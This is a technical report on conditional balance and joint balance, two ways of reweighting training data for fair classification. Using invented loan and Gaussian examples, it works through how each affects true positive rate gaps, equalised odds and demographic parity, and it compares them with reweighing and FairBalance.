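# Conditional balance and joint balance as training distributions for fair classification

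## The two balanced training distributions and the fairness criteria they are meant to serve

A classifier is a program that sorts examples into classes, such as loan applicants into those who will repay and those who will default. Training fits it to past examples with known classes, usually by minimizing its average error on them. If a class contains few members of a protected group (a gender, an ethnicity, an age band), the classifier can do badly on them while barely raising its average error. One family of remedies changes the mix of training examples and keeps the training procedure the same. Conditional balance (CB) and joint balance (JB) are two such mixes. CB gives every protected group an equal share within each class and leaves the class shares unchanged. JB makes every combination of class and group equally common.

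To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers from two ethnic groups, A and B.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 675 | 125 | 800 |
| Defaulted | 75 | 125 | 200 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

Each of the four inner numbers is the size of a cell, meaning all examples that share one class and one protected group. The base rate of a group is the share of its members who actually belong to the positive class, which here means repayment. It is 90% for group A and 50% for group B, so class and group are correlated. Group B makes up 25% of all borrowers, 16% of those who repaid and 62% of those who defaulted. A classifier that picks up a proxy for ethnicity in the application, such as a postcode, can lower its average error by giving lower scores to applicants who appear to belong to group B, which harms the 125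 people in that group who did repay.

Y is the class and Z is the protected group. There are C classes and G groups, both two in this example. The count is n(y,z) for a cell, n(y) for a whole class, n(z) for a whole group, and n in total. P denotes shares in the original data, and Q denotes shares in the rebalanced data.

### The fairness criteria

Suppose the bank trains a classifier on these records, and it makes the following predictions for the same people.

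| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers predicted to repay | 621 of 675 (92%) | 95 of 125 (76%) |
| Defaulters predicted to repay | 30 of 75 (40%) | 25 of 125 (20%) |
| All borrowers predicted to repay | 651 of 750 (87%) | 120 of 250 (48%) |

The top row shows the true positive rate (TPR), the share of truly positive cases that the model predicts to be positive. The row below shows the false positive rate (FPR), the share of truly negative cases that the model predicts to be positive. Equal opportunity requires the same TPR in every protected group. This model fails that criterion with a TPR gap of 16 percentage points, and a person in group B who would repay is three times as likely to be turned away as one in group A. Equalised odds requires both the same TPR and the same FPR in every group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduces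 both criteria and defines equalised odds as independence of the prediction and the protected attribute given the true class.

Demographic parity requires the same share of positive predictions in every group, regardless of the true class. This model's shares differ by 39 points. A classifier that predicted every borrower correctly would satisfy equalised odds, with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of zero in both groups, but it would violate demographic parity by 40 points because the base rates differ by that much. None of the criteria requires accuracy, since approving 80% of applicants at random would satisfy them all.

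With more than two classes there is no single positive outcome, and a classifier that assigns people to occupations has no obvious "advantage" class. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, treat each class in turn as the positive one and everything else as negative. The TPR for a class is then its recall, the share of true surgeons (say) whom the model labels as surgeons, and equal opportunity means equal recall across groups for every class. To get one number they take the root mean square of the gaps:

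GAP = √( (1/C) · Σ_y gap(y)² )

Because the gaps are squared, a large gap in one class counts for more than several small ones. The bank's model has a recall gap of 20 points for "defaulted" (60% in group A and 80% in group B) and 16 points for the other class, so its GAP is √((16² + 20²)/2), or about 18 points. In the binary case, GAP is zero only if the TPR and the FPR are both equal across groups. A binary experiment that reports GAP therefore measures distance from equalised odds, even if it is described as a test of equal opportunity.

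### Conditional balance and joint balance

Han, Shen and colleagues define both targets by the shares they impose.

CB: Q(z|y) = 1/G for every class y, with Q(y) = P(y)

JB: Q(y,z) = 1/(CG) for every cell

In the loan data, conditional balance (CB) splits both the 800 repayers and the 200 defaulters evenly between the two groups. Joint balance (JB) gives the four combinations of group and outcome a quarter of the data each, regardless of their original sizes.

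Neither target requires new data. Each example can keep its place in the training set while its error counts for more or less. The weight of an example is the share its cell should have divided by the share it does have, and this gives

CB weight: n(y) / (G · n(y,z))

JB weight: n / (C · G · n(y,z))

Multiplying all the weights by the same constant does not move the minimum of the average loss, so most papers drop the constants and write the weights as proportional to n(y)/n(y,z) for CB and to 1/n(y,z) for JB. With the constants included, the weights average one and the weighted counts still sum to 1,000.

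| Cell | Count | CB weight | Weighted count under CB | JB weight | Weighted count under JB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid, group A | 675 | 0.59 | 400 | 0.37 | 250 |
| Repaid, group B | 125 | 3.20 | 400 | 2.00 | 250 |
| Defaulted, group A | 75 | 1.33 | 100 | 3.33 | 250 |
| Defaulted, group B | 125 | 0.80 | 100 | 2.00 | 250 |

Repayers in group B gain most under CB, where their share of the training loss rises from 12.5% to 40%. Under JB their share is 25%, and each defaulter in group A gets the largest weight because theirs is the smallest cell. Defaulters in group B lose a little influence under CB, but their influence doubles under JB. A bank that moved from CB to JB would therefore take weight away from repayers in group B, whom the original classifier served worst, and give more to defaulters in both groups, even though both distributions count as balanced.

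Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, write the same thing in terms of the loss. Let L(y,z) be the average loss within a cell. Ordinary training minimises the sum of the cell losses weighted by cell size:

Σ_y Σ_z [n(y,z)/n] · L(y,z)

CB replaces this by

Σ_y [n(y)/n] · (1/G) · Σ_z L(y,z)

and JB by

(1/(CG)) · Σ_y Σ_z L(y,z)

Conditional balance (CB) weights each class by its size but weights the groups within it equally. Joint balance (JB) gives the model's average loss on a subgroup of 75 people the same weight as its average loss on a subgroup of 675.

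Under either target, balancing changes only the weight of each cell as a whole and leaves the distribution of features within it the same. The repayers of group B, for example, keep the same proportions of incomes, postcodes and payment histories. Balancing can therefore remove the association between class and group in the table above, but any association that runs through the features within a cell remains.

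### How the two targets are related

JB is CB with an added step that equalises the classes. The JB weight is the CB weight multiplied by n/(C · n(y)), the ordinary correction for class imbalance, which depends only on the class. This factor is 0.625 for repayers and 2.5 for defaulters, so the repayers of group B, whose CB weight is 3.2, have a JB weight of 3.2 × 0.625 = 2.

When the classes are already equal in size, n(y) = n/C, the factor is one and the two targets are the same distribution. This is not unusual. Han, Baldwin and Cohn use a training set called Moji, which contains 100,000 tweets labelled happy or sad and grouped by whether their language resembles African American or Standard American English. Its builders made the classes equal and the groups equal but skewed the combinations, so that 40% of the tweets are happy and African American, 40% are sad and Standard American, and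 the other two combinations make up 10% each. CB and JB both bring every combination to 25%, with a weight of 0.625 for the large ones and 2.5 for the small ones. An experiment on such data can therefore provide evidence about balancing in general, but it can't show whether one target is better than the other.

The extra factor matters more when class sizes are more unequal. With 28 classes, a class that holds 0.5% of the data gets a factor of about seven on top of its CB weight. If one group is rare within that class, the two corrections multiply, and a few dozen people can account for one fifty-sixth of the whole loss. Han, Baldwin and Cohn therefore warn that JB is highly vulnerable to the size of minority groups when classes are imbalanced.

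### Four targets that make class and group independent

CB, JB and two other distributions make class and group statistically independent, so the share of every cell is the product of its class share and its group share, Q(y,z) = Q(y) · Q(z). The class shares and group shares therefore determine the whole distribution. Each set of shares can stay as it is in the data or become uniform, which gives four targets. The table gives weighted counts for the loan data, in the order repaid A, repaid B, defaulted A, defaulted B.

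| | Group shares kept (75% and 25%) | Group shares uniform |
|---|---|---|
| **Class shares kept (80% and 20%)** | Reweighing: weight n(y)·n(z) / (n·n(y,z)); 600, 200, 150, 50 | CB: weight n(y) / (G·n(y,z)); 400, 400, 100, 100 |
| **Class shares uniform** | FairBalance: weight n(z) / (C·n(y,z)); 375, 125, 375, 125 | JB: weight n / (C·G·n(y,z)); 250, 250, 250, 250 |

Reweighing, the oldest of the four, removes the correlation between group and class without changing the total weight of any group or class. FairBalance, from the paper of the same name by Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), equalises the classes within each group and keeps the groups' relative sizes. They also test FairBalanceVariant, which ignores group size and uses the weight 1/n(y,z), making it the same as JB.

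All four methods give both groups the same weighted base rate, 80% in the upper row and 50% in the lower one, but they weight group B's repayers very differently. The weight is 1.6 under reweighing, 3.2 under CB and 2 under JB. FairBalance leaves it at 1 because group B already has as many repayers as defaulters.

A simpler approach balances only the group totals, with a weight of n/(G · n(z)). Each member of group A then counts 0.67 times and each member of group B twice. Both groups now have a weighted total of 500, but their base rates are still 90% and 50%, because repayers and defaulters in the same group get the same weight. In the original data, the odds of repayment are 9 to 1 in group A and 1 to 1 in group B, so the odds ratio is 9. Any weight that depends only on the group, or only on the class, cancels out of this ratio. Reducing the ratio to 1, where the base rates are equal,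 requires weights that vary by combination of group and class.

Balancing the classes alone fails for the same reason, and it can also make the group shares less equal. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) describes a case with two groups of equal size, in which a quarter of the examples are positive. One group contains all of the positives and a third of the negatives, so balancing the classes makes it twice as large as the other. In the loan data, balancing the classes brings the group shares closer together but widens the difference in base rates from 40 to 49 percentage points.

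### Origins of the targets and clashes between names

Reweighing comes from Kamiran and Calders's *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2011) and was meant to serve demographic parity. They measure discrimination as the difference between the groups' shares of positive outcomes, and they wanted to bring it to zero in the training data without changing any labels. The weight for each combination of group and label is the share of the data it would have if group and label were independent, divided by its actual share. In their worked example, four of five male job applicants and two of five female applicants succeed. Successful women get a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5, unsuccessful women 0.67, successful men 0.75 and the one unsuccessful man 2. The weighted success rate is then 60% for both sexes, which matches the original overall rate. CB would produce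 identical weights here because the example has equal numbers of men and women; the two methods differ only when the groups differ in size. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) uses reweighing as the baseline for weights found by an evolutionary search, and *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) examines its side effects on small groups with high base rates.

CB comes from computer vision. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested whether image classifiers would still exaggerate gender stereotypes after training on balanced pictures. They built training sets in which, for every label, the ratio of images of men to images of women lay between 1/α and α, and lowered α from 3 to 2 to 1. In imSitu, where each image has one verb label, they could discard pictures of the over-represented gender. In COCO, where a picture can show many objects, they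 had to remove images label by label until all the constraints held. This procedure does not necessarily preserve the class shares. Applied to the loan data with α = 1, it would keep 125 repayers and 75 defaulters from each group, and the share of repayers would fall from 80% to 62.5%. Han, Baldwin and Cohn reconstructed CB in the form that keeps the class shares.

JB entered the fairness literature as a baseline for another method. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that needs no information about protected groups and compares it with two weightings that do. One weights each person by the inverse frequency of their group, which balances the group totals. The other, JB, weights each person by the inverse frequency of their combination of group and class.

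Han, Baldwin and Cohn then wrote group-total balancing, CB and JB in one notation and added a fourth objective, which equalises the groups within the advantaged class and leaves the other data unchanged. In the loan data, that would mean 400 repayers from each group, with the defaulters still at 75 and 125, so group and repayment would remain somewhat correlated. With many classes, each class takes its turn as the advantaged one and the formula becomes the same as CB's, so their multi-class results labelled "EO" are results for CB. Han, Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) include all of these objectives in the open-source toolkit *fairlib*, where they use the names CB and JB.

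These names are not used consistently. Schrouff and colleagues call a distribution "jointly balanced" when they have multiplied the original one by P(y)P(z)/P(y,z), which is reweighing and preserves the class and group totals. But they also list matching the number of examples in all cells as a way to carry this out, and that yields JB. Both procedures make class and group independent, which is enough for their argument, but in the loan data reweighing leaves 50 weighted defaulters in group B, while JB leaves 250.

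The word "group" is also ambiguous. In research on classifiers that rely on misleading cues, such as the background of a photograph, a group is usually a subdivision of a class, which corresponds to a cell in this report. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) contrasts class-balancing with group-balancing, and its "group-balancing" is close to JB rather than to equal group totals. "Balance" can also describe a model's output. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) use "balance for the positive class" to mean that the actual positives in each group receive the same average score. This criterion is related to equal opportunity, and a classifier can satisfy or violate it regardless of its training data.

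### Two routes to the same target

A target distribution sets how much each cell should count, and there are two common ways to reach it. Instance reweighting keeps all the examples and multiplies each one's loss by its weight. Down-sampling discards examples at random from the larger cells until the cells have the right proportions, then trains as usual. Upsampling is less drastic than down-sampling and draws examples from small cells more often, so that they repeat during training. Kamiran and Calders proposed a mix of discarding and duplicating examples for learning algorithms that cannot handle weights.

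Both routes lead to the same loss function on average over the random draws, but they leave different amounts of information. To reach JB in the loan data by discarding, the bank must cut every cell to the size of the smallest, 75, which keeps 300 of its 1,000 records. CB keeps only slightly more, about 312. Group B has 125 repayers, so the bank can keep 250 repayers in all, and it can keep only about 62 defaulters if the share of repayers is to stay at 80%. In general, the fraction of the data that survives is C·G times the smallest cell's share of the data for JB, and G times the smallest share that any group has within any class for CB. A single tiny cell can therefore make JB discard most of the data, while CB discards much of it when the groups are very unequal within any one class, whatever the size of that class.

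With many classes, down-sampling to JB keeps a much smaller fraction of the training data than down-sampling to CB. Bios is a corpus of online biographies labelled with one of 28 occupations and with the gender of the person described. Han, Baldwin and Cohn down-sampled its 257,000 training examples to 37,000 for CB and 5,000 for JB. The JB set has about 90 examples for each of the 56 combinations of occupation and gender.

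Weighting avoids this loss, but a few heavily weighted people can dominate the fit. Survey statisticians measure this effect by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights, which gives the equivalent number of equally weighted records. For the weighted loan data, that number is about 578 under CB and 519 under JB. Both are well above the number of records that down-sampling keeps, but well below 1,000.

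Whether the data are balanced by downsampling or by reweighting affects the result, so a fair comparison of conditional balance (CB) with joint balance (JB) has to use the same method for both. Published comparisons do not always do this. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, by Han, Shen and colleagues, the method labelled "downsampling" aims at CB and the method labelled "reweighting" aims at JB, so a difference between their results could come from the target distribution, the balancing method, or both.

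## What each target implies for equal opportunity and demographic parity

CB and JB reweight whole cells without changing the examples inside them, which explains most of what they can and can't do for fairness.

### A fixed classifier keeps its TPR and FPR gaps

Take a classifier h that has finished training, with h(x) = 1 when it predicts the positive class for features x and h(x) = 0 otherwise. Its true positive rate in group z is

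TPR(z) = Σ_x h(x) · P(x | Y=1, Z=z)

and the FPR is the same sum with Y=0. No cell size appears in either formula. CB and JB replace P(y,z) with Q(y,z) and keep P(x|y,z), so the classifier has the same TPR and FPR in each group on the original data, on the CB data and on the JB data.

The bank's classifier approved 92% of the repayers in group A and 76% of those in group B. These rates correspond to 368 of 400 and 304 of 400 with CB weights, and 230 of 250 and 190 of 250 with JB weights, so the gap remains 16 points. Overall accuracy falls from 86% on the original records to 81% under CB and 77% under JB, because balancing gives more weight to the people the classifier judges badly.

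Balancing the test set therefore doesn't change a model's measured equal opportunity, apart from the noise added if the bank discards records to do it. Balancing can help only through training, by producing a different classifier.

### Demographic parity depends on the base rates

The share of a group that a classifier predicts to be positive mixes its TPR and FPR in proportion to the group's base rate b(z):

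share predicted positive = b(z) · TPR(z) + [1 − b(z)] · FPR(z)

Balancing changes b(z), so it changes the demographic parity gap even when the classifier stays the same. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, split the gap exactly. With Δ for group A's rate minus group B's, it equals

b(A) · ΔTPR + [1 − b(A)] · ΔFPR + [b(A) − b(B)] · [TPR(B) − FPR(B)]

For the bank, this is 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 20 + 40 × 0.56 = 14.4 + 2 + 22.4 = 38.8 points. More than half of the gap comes from the difference in base rates. That part disappears on balanced data, where both groups have the same base rate, and the gap falls to 16.8 points under CB and 18 under JB. The bank would still approve the same people, so the gap among its real applicants would remain 38.8 points.

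If the classifier satisfies equalised odds, ΔTPR and ΔFPR are both zero. The demographic parity gap is then zero on balanced data, while at deployment it is

(TPR − FPR) · [b(A) − b(B)]

Suppose the TPR is 0.8 and the FPR is 0.2 in both groups, and the base rates are 0.6 and 0.3. The classifier predicts positive for 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the first group and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of the second. The gap of 0.18 is the difference between the TPR and FPR (0.6) times the difference between the base rates (0.3). It is zero only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR, which would make the classifier useless.

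A classifier with equalised odds has a demographic parity gap no larger than the difference in base rates, because TPR − FPR can't exceed one. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) prove this bound in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, and a perfect classifier reaches it. They also restate an earlier result that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity exactly, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference in base rates. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, at least one group must then have an error rate of 15% or more.

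*Reweighting is not Harmless* simulated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people each, with a condition that affected about 10% of group B and 13.5% of group A. Reweighing made the weighted base rates equal in training, as CB and JB also do. On test data with the natural base rates, the gap between the groups' positive prediction rates fell by about half, from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points.

Demographic parity also does not guarantee equal opportunity, even on JB data. Rivas and Frank construct a case where both groups have a base rate of one half, as they do under JB. One group has a TPR of t and an FPR of zero, and the other has a TPR of zero and an FPR of t. Both groups receive positive predictions at the rate t/2, so demographic parity holds exactly, but the TPR gap is t, which can be as large as 100 points.

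The effect was milder in their experiments on Adult, a set of US census records labelled by whether a person earns over $50,000. They trained models to resist small adversarial changes to the inputs, then added a limit on the parity gap. For a small neural network, the limit cut the gap between men and women from 18.3 to 10 points, and the TPR went from 8.7 points higher for men to 8.7 points higher for women. For logistic regression, the TPR went from 17.3 points higher for men to 3 points higher for women. There were only three runs of each, and the results varied by about five points between runs, so the reversal is clearer for the neural network.

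### What training forces when the base rates are equal

The invariance result applies to a classifier that is already fixed, whereas Yu and colleagues prove two propositions about what happens to the trained model. Their model is a logistic regression that takes the protected group as an input and minimises a weighted cross-entropy loss. They assume that all labels are correct (Assumption 3.1) and that the data distribution in each group is independent (Assumption 3.2).

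The model scores each person from 0 to 1, estimating the probability that they belong to the positive class. Let s(y,z) be the average score in cell (y,z) and W(y,z) the cell's weighted count. Yu and colleagues use these averages in place of the TPR and FPR, with s(1,z) replacing group z's TPR and s(0,z) its FPR.

At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to the intercept is zero. That derivative is proportional to the weighted sum of (score − label) over all examples. Yu and colleagues use Assumption 3.2 to split the sum into a separate zero sum for every group:

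W(1,z) · [s(1,z) − 1] + W(0,z) · s(0,z) = 0

If every group has its own coefficient, the split requires no assumption, because the derivative with respect to that coefficient is the same sum over that group alone. A model with one coefficient for sex and another for race has no separate equation for a group such as Black women, so the split requires the assumption there. A penalty on the size of the coefficients also breaks the equality.

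Proposition 3.3 gives a necessary condition for equalised odds. Suppose the average scores satisfy equalised odds, so that s(1,z) = c₁ and s(0,z) = c₀ in every group. Substituting these into the equation gives

W(1,z) / W(0,z) = c₀ / (1 − c₁)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the group, so every group must have the same ratio of weighted positives to weighted negatives. Therefore, ordinary training on groups with different base rates can't reach equalised odds in average scores unless the scores are perfect. CB, JB, reweighing and FairBalance all equalise this ratio across groups.

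Proposition 3.4 concerns the case where the ratio is one, so that positives and negatives have equal weight in each group. Then W(1,z) = W(0,z) cancels from the equation and leaves

s(1,z) + s(0,z) = 1

for every group. The sum of the TPR and the FPR is the same everywhere, which makes the average odds difference, the mean of ΔTPR and ΔFPR, equal to zero. JB and FairBalance satisfy this condition. CB and reweighing satisfy it only when the classes were already equal in size.

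The same steps work for any shared base rate. Let p be the weighted share of positives in training. Dividing each group's equation by its total weight gives p · s(1,z) + (1 − p) · s(0,z) = p, and subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

p · ΔTPR + (1 − p) · ΔFPR = 0

for average scores on the training data. The left-hand side is the difference between the groups' average scores on the balanced data. What training enforces is thus a form of demographic parity on the balanced data, and equal opportunity does not follow from it.

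Under JB, p is one half, so a TPR gap must come with an FPR gap of the same size in the opposite direction. Under CB, p is the original share of positives. If that share is 0.1, then ΔTPR = −9 · ΔFPR, so a one-point FPR gap comes with a nine-point TPR gap. In the loan data, p is 0.8, so a four-point FPR gap comes with a one-point TPR gap. CB therefore constrains the gap more tightly in the larger class than in the smaller one.

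Neither target guarantees equal opportunity, even when the model satisfies the equation exactly. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the features identify the class perfectly in group A and carry no information in group B. Under JB, the model gives A's positives a score of 1, A's negatives 0, and everyone in group B 0.5, so the TPR gap in average scores is 50 points. Under CB with p = 0.1, everyone in group B gets 0.1 and the gap is 90 points.

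Yu and colleagues found the same thing in their own training data, where FairBalance brought the average odds difference close to zero on eight datasets but left average-score TPR gaps of up to nine points.

The relation holds for any calibrated score, not only for logistic regression. A score is calibrated if 70% of the people who receive a score of 0.7 are positive, and likewise for every other score. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) proves that if a score is calibrated within a group, its average false positive and false negative rates for that group lie on a line whose slope depends only on the group's base rate. Groups with different base rates have different lines, which meet only where prediction is perfect. Balancing puts both groups on the same line, but the group with less informative features will be further from the point of perfect prediction.

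These implications hold only if the model takes the group as an input. Without it, training produces a single equation for the pooled data, so an excess of positive scores in one group can offset a shortage in the other.

### Both targets remove group-specific thresholds

The equation limits the combinations of gaps that can occur, without determining which one does. For that it helps to look at the Bayes-optimal classifier, the one that makes the fewest errors on average when the true probabilities are known. A flexible model with plenty of data approaches it. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, write it as a comparison between the evidence in a person's features and the class odds in the person's group. For a training distribution Q, it predicts the positive class when

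P(x | Y=1, Z=z) / P(x | Y=0, Z=z) ≥ Q(0,z) / Q(1,z)

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common these features are among the group's positives than among its negatives. Balancing does not change this ratio, but it sets the threshold on the right-hand side.

| Training data | Threshold for group A | Threshold for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loan data | 1/9 | 1 |
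| CB | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| JB | 1 | 1 |

On the original data, an applicant from group B needs evidence nine times as strong as an applicant from group A does to be approved. CB and JB both remove this difference, but they set the common threshold at different levels. CB lowers group B's threshold to a quarter of its original value and raises group A's. JB leaves group B's threshold unchanged, since half of that group already repays, and raises group A's ninefold. In this idealised case, JB would shrink the TPR gap by lowering group A's TPR, and the bank would approve no more of the creditworthy applicants in group B.

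The threshold depends only on the ratio of positives to negatives within the group, so the groups' total weights don't affect it. Reweighing and CB then lead to the same classifier. So do FairBalance and JB, as Yu and colleagues note. The classifiers within each pair can differ when the data are limited, when the model is too simple to fit every group, or when it doesn't take group membership as an input.

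The simulated results on reweighing are therefore informative about CB, since the model was a correctly specified logistic regression with the group as an input and CB would give the same predictions apart from sampling noise. When group A made up a fifth of the population, reweighing lowered its log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a predicted probability p) by 0.26, and the model missed 36.8% of the group's true cases, up from 30.7%. The gap in missed cases between the groups narrowed from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from the extra misses in group A. Overall accuracy moved by less than 0.1 points, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal the change. JB would instead have raised the log-odds by 1.86 in group A and 2.20 in group B, and the model would have found more true cases in both groups but produced many more false alarms.

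JB also removes the penalty on rare classes. The Bayes-optimal classifier picks the class with the highest log P(x|y,z) + log Q(y|z). Under CB, a class that makes up 0.5% of the data is chosen over one that makes up 10% only if its likelihood is more than 20 times as high, whichever group the person belongs to. Under JB, Q(y|z) is the same for every class, so only the likelihoods matter, and recall tends to rise for rare classes and fall for common ones.

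JB can widen or narrow the recall gap between men and women. A classifier that never predicts a rare occupation has zero recall for both, and so has no gap. Once training with JB leads the model to predict that occupation, its recall may be higher for one gender than for the other.

For binary classes and an ideal model, choosing between the targets amounts to choosing a cut-off. An optimal score under CB equals p exactly when the likelihood ratio is one, which is JB's threshold. Training on CB data and predicting positive at scores of p or more, instead of one half or more, therefore gives the same decisions as training on JB data. Real models have limited capacity and data, so the weights also affect which errors training reduces most.

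### A worked example

Suppose there is one feature, normally distributed with unit variance in every cell. In group A its mean is 1 for positives and −1 for negatives. In group B the means are 0.5 and −0.5, so the feature separates the classes less well. The groups are equally large and have base rates of 15% and 5%, so the overall base rate is 10%. The table gives the rates of the Bayes-optimal classifier that uses the group as an input, for each training distribution.

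| Training data | TPR, A | TPR, B | FPR, A | FPR, B | Predicted positive at deployment, A and B | Error rate at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 1% | 3.1% | under 0.1% | 10.9% and 0.1% | 7.2% |
| CB | 46% | 4% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 8.4% and 0.6% | 7.4% |
| JB | 84% | 69% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 26.1% and 32.8% | 23.4% |

The CB row follows from the likelihood ratio at x, which is e^(2x) in group A and e^x in group B, and the threshold on that ratio, which is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The classifier therefore predicts positive when x ≥ (log 9)/2 = 1.10 in group A and when x ≥ log 9 = 2.20 in group B. Positives in group B have a mean of 0.5, so the cutoff is 1.70 standard deviations above their mean and only 4% of them reach it. Under JB the threshold is 1, so the cutoff is x = 0 in both groups.

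Both targets apply the same standard of evidence to both groups, but both leave a large TPR gap, 42 points with CB and 15 with JB. Group B's feature seldom provides strong evidence, so a high standard excludes nearly all of the group's positives. JB narrows the gap because its standard is lower, but the error rate more than triples. JB also reverses the demographic parity gap, so group B receives more positive predictions than group A even though its base rate is a third as high.

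CB reduced the TPR gap here from 55 points to 42, but it can also widen the gap. If we swap the base rates, so that group B has 15% positives and group A has 5%, training on the original data gives group B the lower threshold. This partly makes up for its weaker feature, and the TPRs are 32% and 11%. CB removes this advantage and produces the same TPRs as in the CB row of the table, so the gap doubles from 21 points to 42.

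The CB row also shows why the equation for average scores doesn't carry over to decisions. Positives score 0.47 on average in group A and 0.19 in group B, and negatives score 0.06 and 0.09. The 28-point gap among positives is nine times the three-point gap among negatives and has the opposite sign, as the equation requires. After the scores are cut at one half, the TPR gap is 42 points and the FPR gap is 1.4 points, with the same sign.

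A model that doesn't take the group as an input must use one cut-off on x for everyone. Under joint balance this changes nothing, since the cut-off is already zero for both groups. Under conditional balance the shared cut-off is 1.56, and the true positive rates are 29% and 15%. The gap between them falls from 42 to 14 points because group B no longer has a more extreme cut-off than group A. A result for a model that takes the group as an input may therefore not apply to one that doesn't, even with the same data and target.

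### Cross-entropy as a stand-in for the TPR

Han and colleagues, in *Balancing out Bias*, give a more direct reason to expect CB to produce equal opportunity. For the positives in group z, the cross-entropy loss L(1,z) is the average of −log(score). They first treat −L(1,z) as an estimate of the logarithm of the group's TPR, then conclude that weighting the groups equally within a class minimises the TPR gap.

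The loss does carry some information about the TPR. A positive whom the model misses has a score of at most one half and so adds at least log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the sum of losses. It follows that

TPR(z) ≥ 1 − L(1,z) / log 2

and a loss of 0.1 guarantees a TPR of at least 86%. With many classes the same bound holds for recall, because the true class can't have a probability above one half if the model prefers another. Once the loss exceeds 0.69, the bound guarantees nothing.

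The geometric mean of the positives' scores, e^(−L), can be a poor estimate of the TPR, which is the share of those scores that pass the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the TPR is 100% if every positive in a group scores 0.51 and zero if every one scores 0.49, although the losses are almost equal.

The group with the higher loss can even have the higher TPR. Suppose 90% of the positives in one group score 0.95 and the rest score 0.001, while in another group 60% score 0.6 and the rest 0.45. The first group has the higher loss, 0.74 against 0.63, because a few confident mistakes add a lot to it. At a threshold of 0.5, it also has the higher TPR, 90% against 60%. Moving weight towards the group with the higher loss would therefore favour the group that already has the higher TPR.

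In the Gaussian example under JB, e^(−L) for the positives is 0.70 in group A and 0.56 in group B. The true TPRs are 0.84 and 0.69, so the estimates are too low but their ratio is about right. Under CB, the estimates are 0.31 and 0.14, while the true TPRs are 0.46 and 0.04. By these estimates, group A's TPR is about twice group B's, but it is actually more than ten times as high. The example suggests that the approximation is least accurate for a rare class whose scores mostly fall well below the cut-off, and CB leaves such classes rare.

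The inference from equal weights to equal rates is even weaker. CB minimises the average of the two groups' losses, which doesn't require those losses to be equal. If one group's positives are harder to recognise, they will still have the higher loss at the minimum. Training also has to keep the loss on negatives low, so the model can't simply raise the scores of all positives. Giving a small group equal weight makes its errors count more, which often narrows the gap, but a method that has to close the gap needs a term for the difference between the groups' losses or rates.

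### Training distributions that do give equal opportunity

Sharma and colleagues call a distribution ideal if the best classifier on it satisfies equal opportunity whatever the relative weight given to the two kinds of error. For one normally distributed feature, this holds if and only if three quantities are the same in both groups: the distance between the class means in standard deviations, the ratio of the two classes' standard deviations, and the odds of the positive class. Balancing equalizes the odds, but no choice of cell weights changes the distance between the class means, which in the Gaussian example is two standard deviations in group A and one in group B. Sharma and colleagues therefore describe their method, which shifts the features themselves, as a possible second stage after reweighing.

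Zhao and colleagues prove a related result without assuming normal distributions. If a learned representation of the features has the same distribution in both groups within each class, every classifier built on it satisfies equalised odds. A similar limit applies in *FairBED*, where Hedman, Alger and colleagues (2026) try to collect data that reveal no link between the target and the protected attribute once the permitted inputs are known. Fairness between groups then follows if the groups have the same distribution of those inputs. Whether real features come close to meeting such conditions is a causal question, because it depends on how the data arose.

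It is also possible to leave the features alone and give up equal base rates. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, start from the most accurate classifier that satisfies a chosen fairness criterion on the original data. They then ask which cell shares would lead ordinary training to that classifier. In their solution, P(x|y,z) stays fixed, as under CB and JB, and each cell's share is multiplied by a factor that depends on a decision threshold H(z) for the group:

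new share of positives in group z ∝ [1 − H(z)] · P(1,z)

new share of negatives in group z ∝ H(z) · P(0,z)

The constant of proportionality is the same for both classes within a group. H(z) is the cut-off that the fair classifier applies to the original probabilities. If no correction is needed, H(z) is one half in both groups. Otherwise, it generally differs between them.

In the Gaussian example with base rates of 15% and 5%, the rule for equal opportunity produces training data with 1.4% positives in group A and 16.5% in group B, reversing the order of the base rates. The resulting classifier has a TPR of 13% in both groups, with FPRs of about 0.1% and 1.7%. It is exactly fair by this criterion but finds few positives in either group, because the most efficient way to equalise the TPRs here is mostly to lower group A's.

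Less severe methods can also equalise the groups' TPRs. For example, training data with 50% positives in group A and 62% in group B would give both groups a TPR of 84%, but group B's FPR would be 50%, against 16% in group A.

This is consistent with Proposition 3.3. Equal base rates in training are necessary for equalised odds, but equal opportunity does not constrain the false positive rate. When one group's features are less informative, equal opportunity generally requires unequal base rates.

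If the deployed classifier can't use group membership, it can't apply a separate threshold to each group. Zeng and colleagues show that the best fair classifier then adjusts its threshold according to the probability that a person with the given features belongs to each group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends this result to several protected attributes at once.

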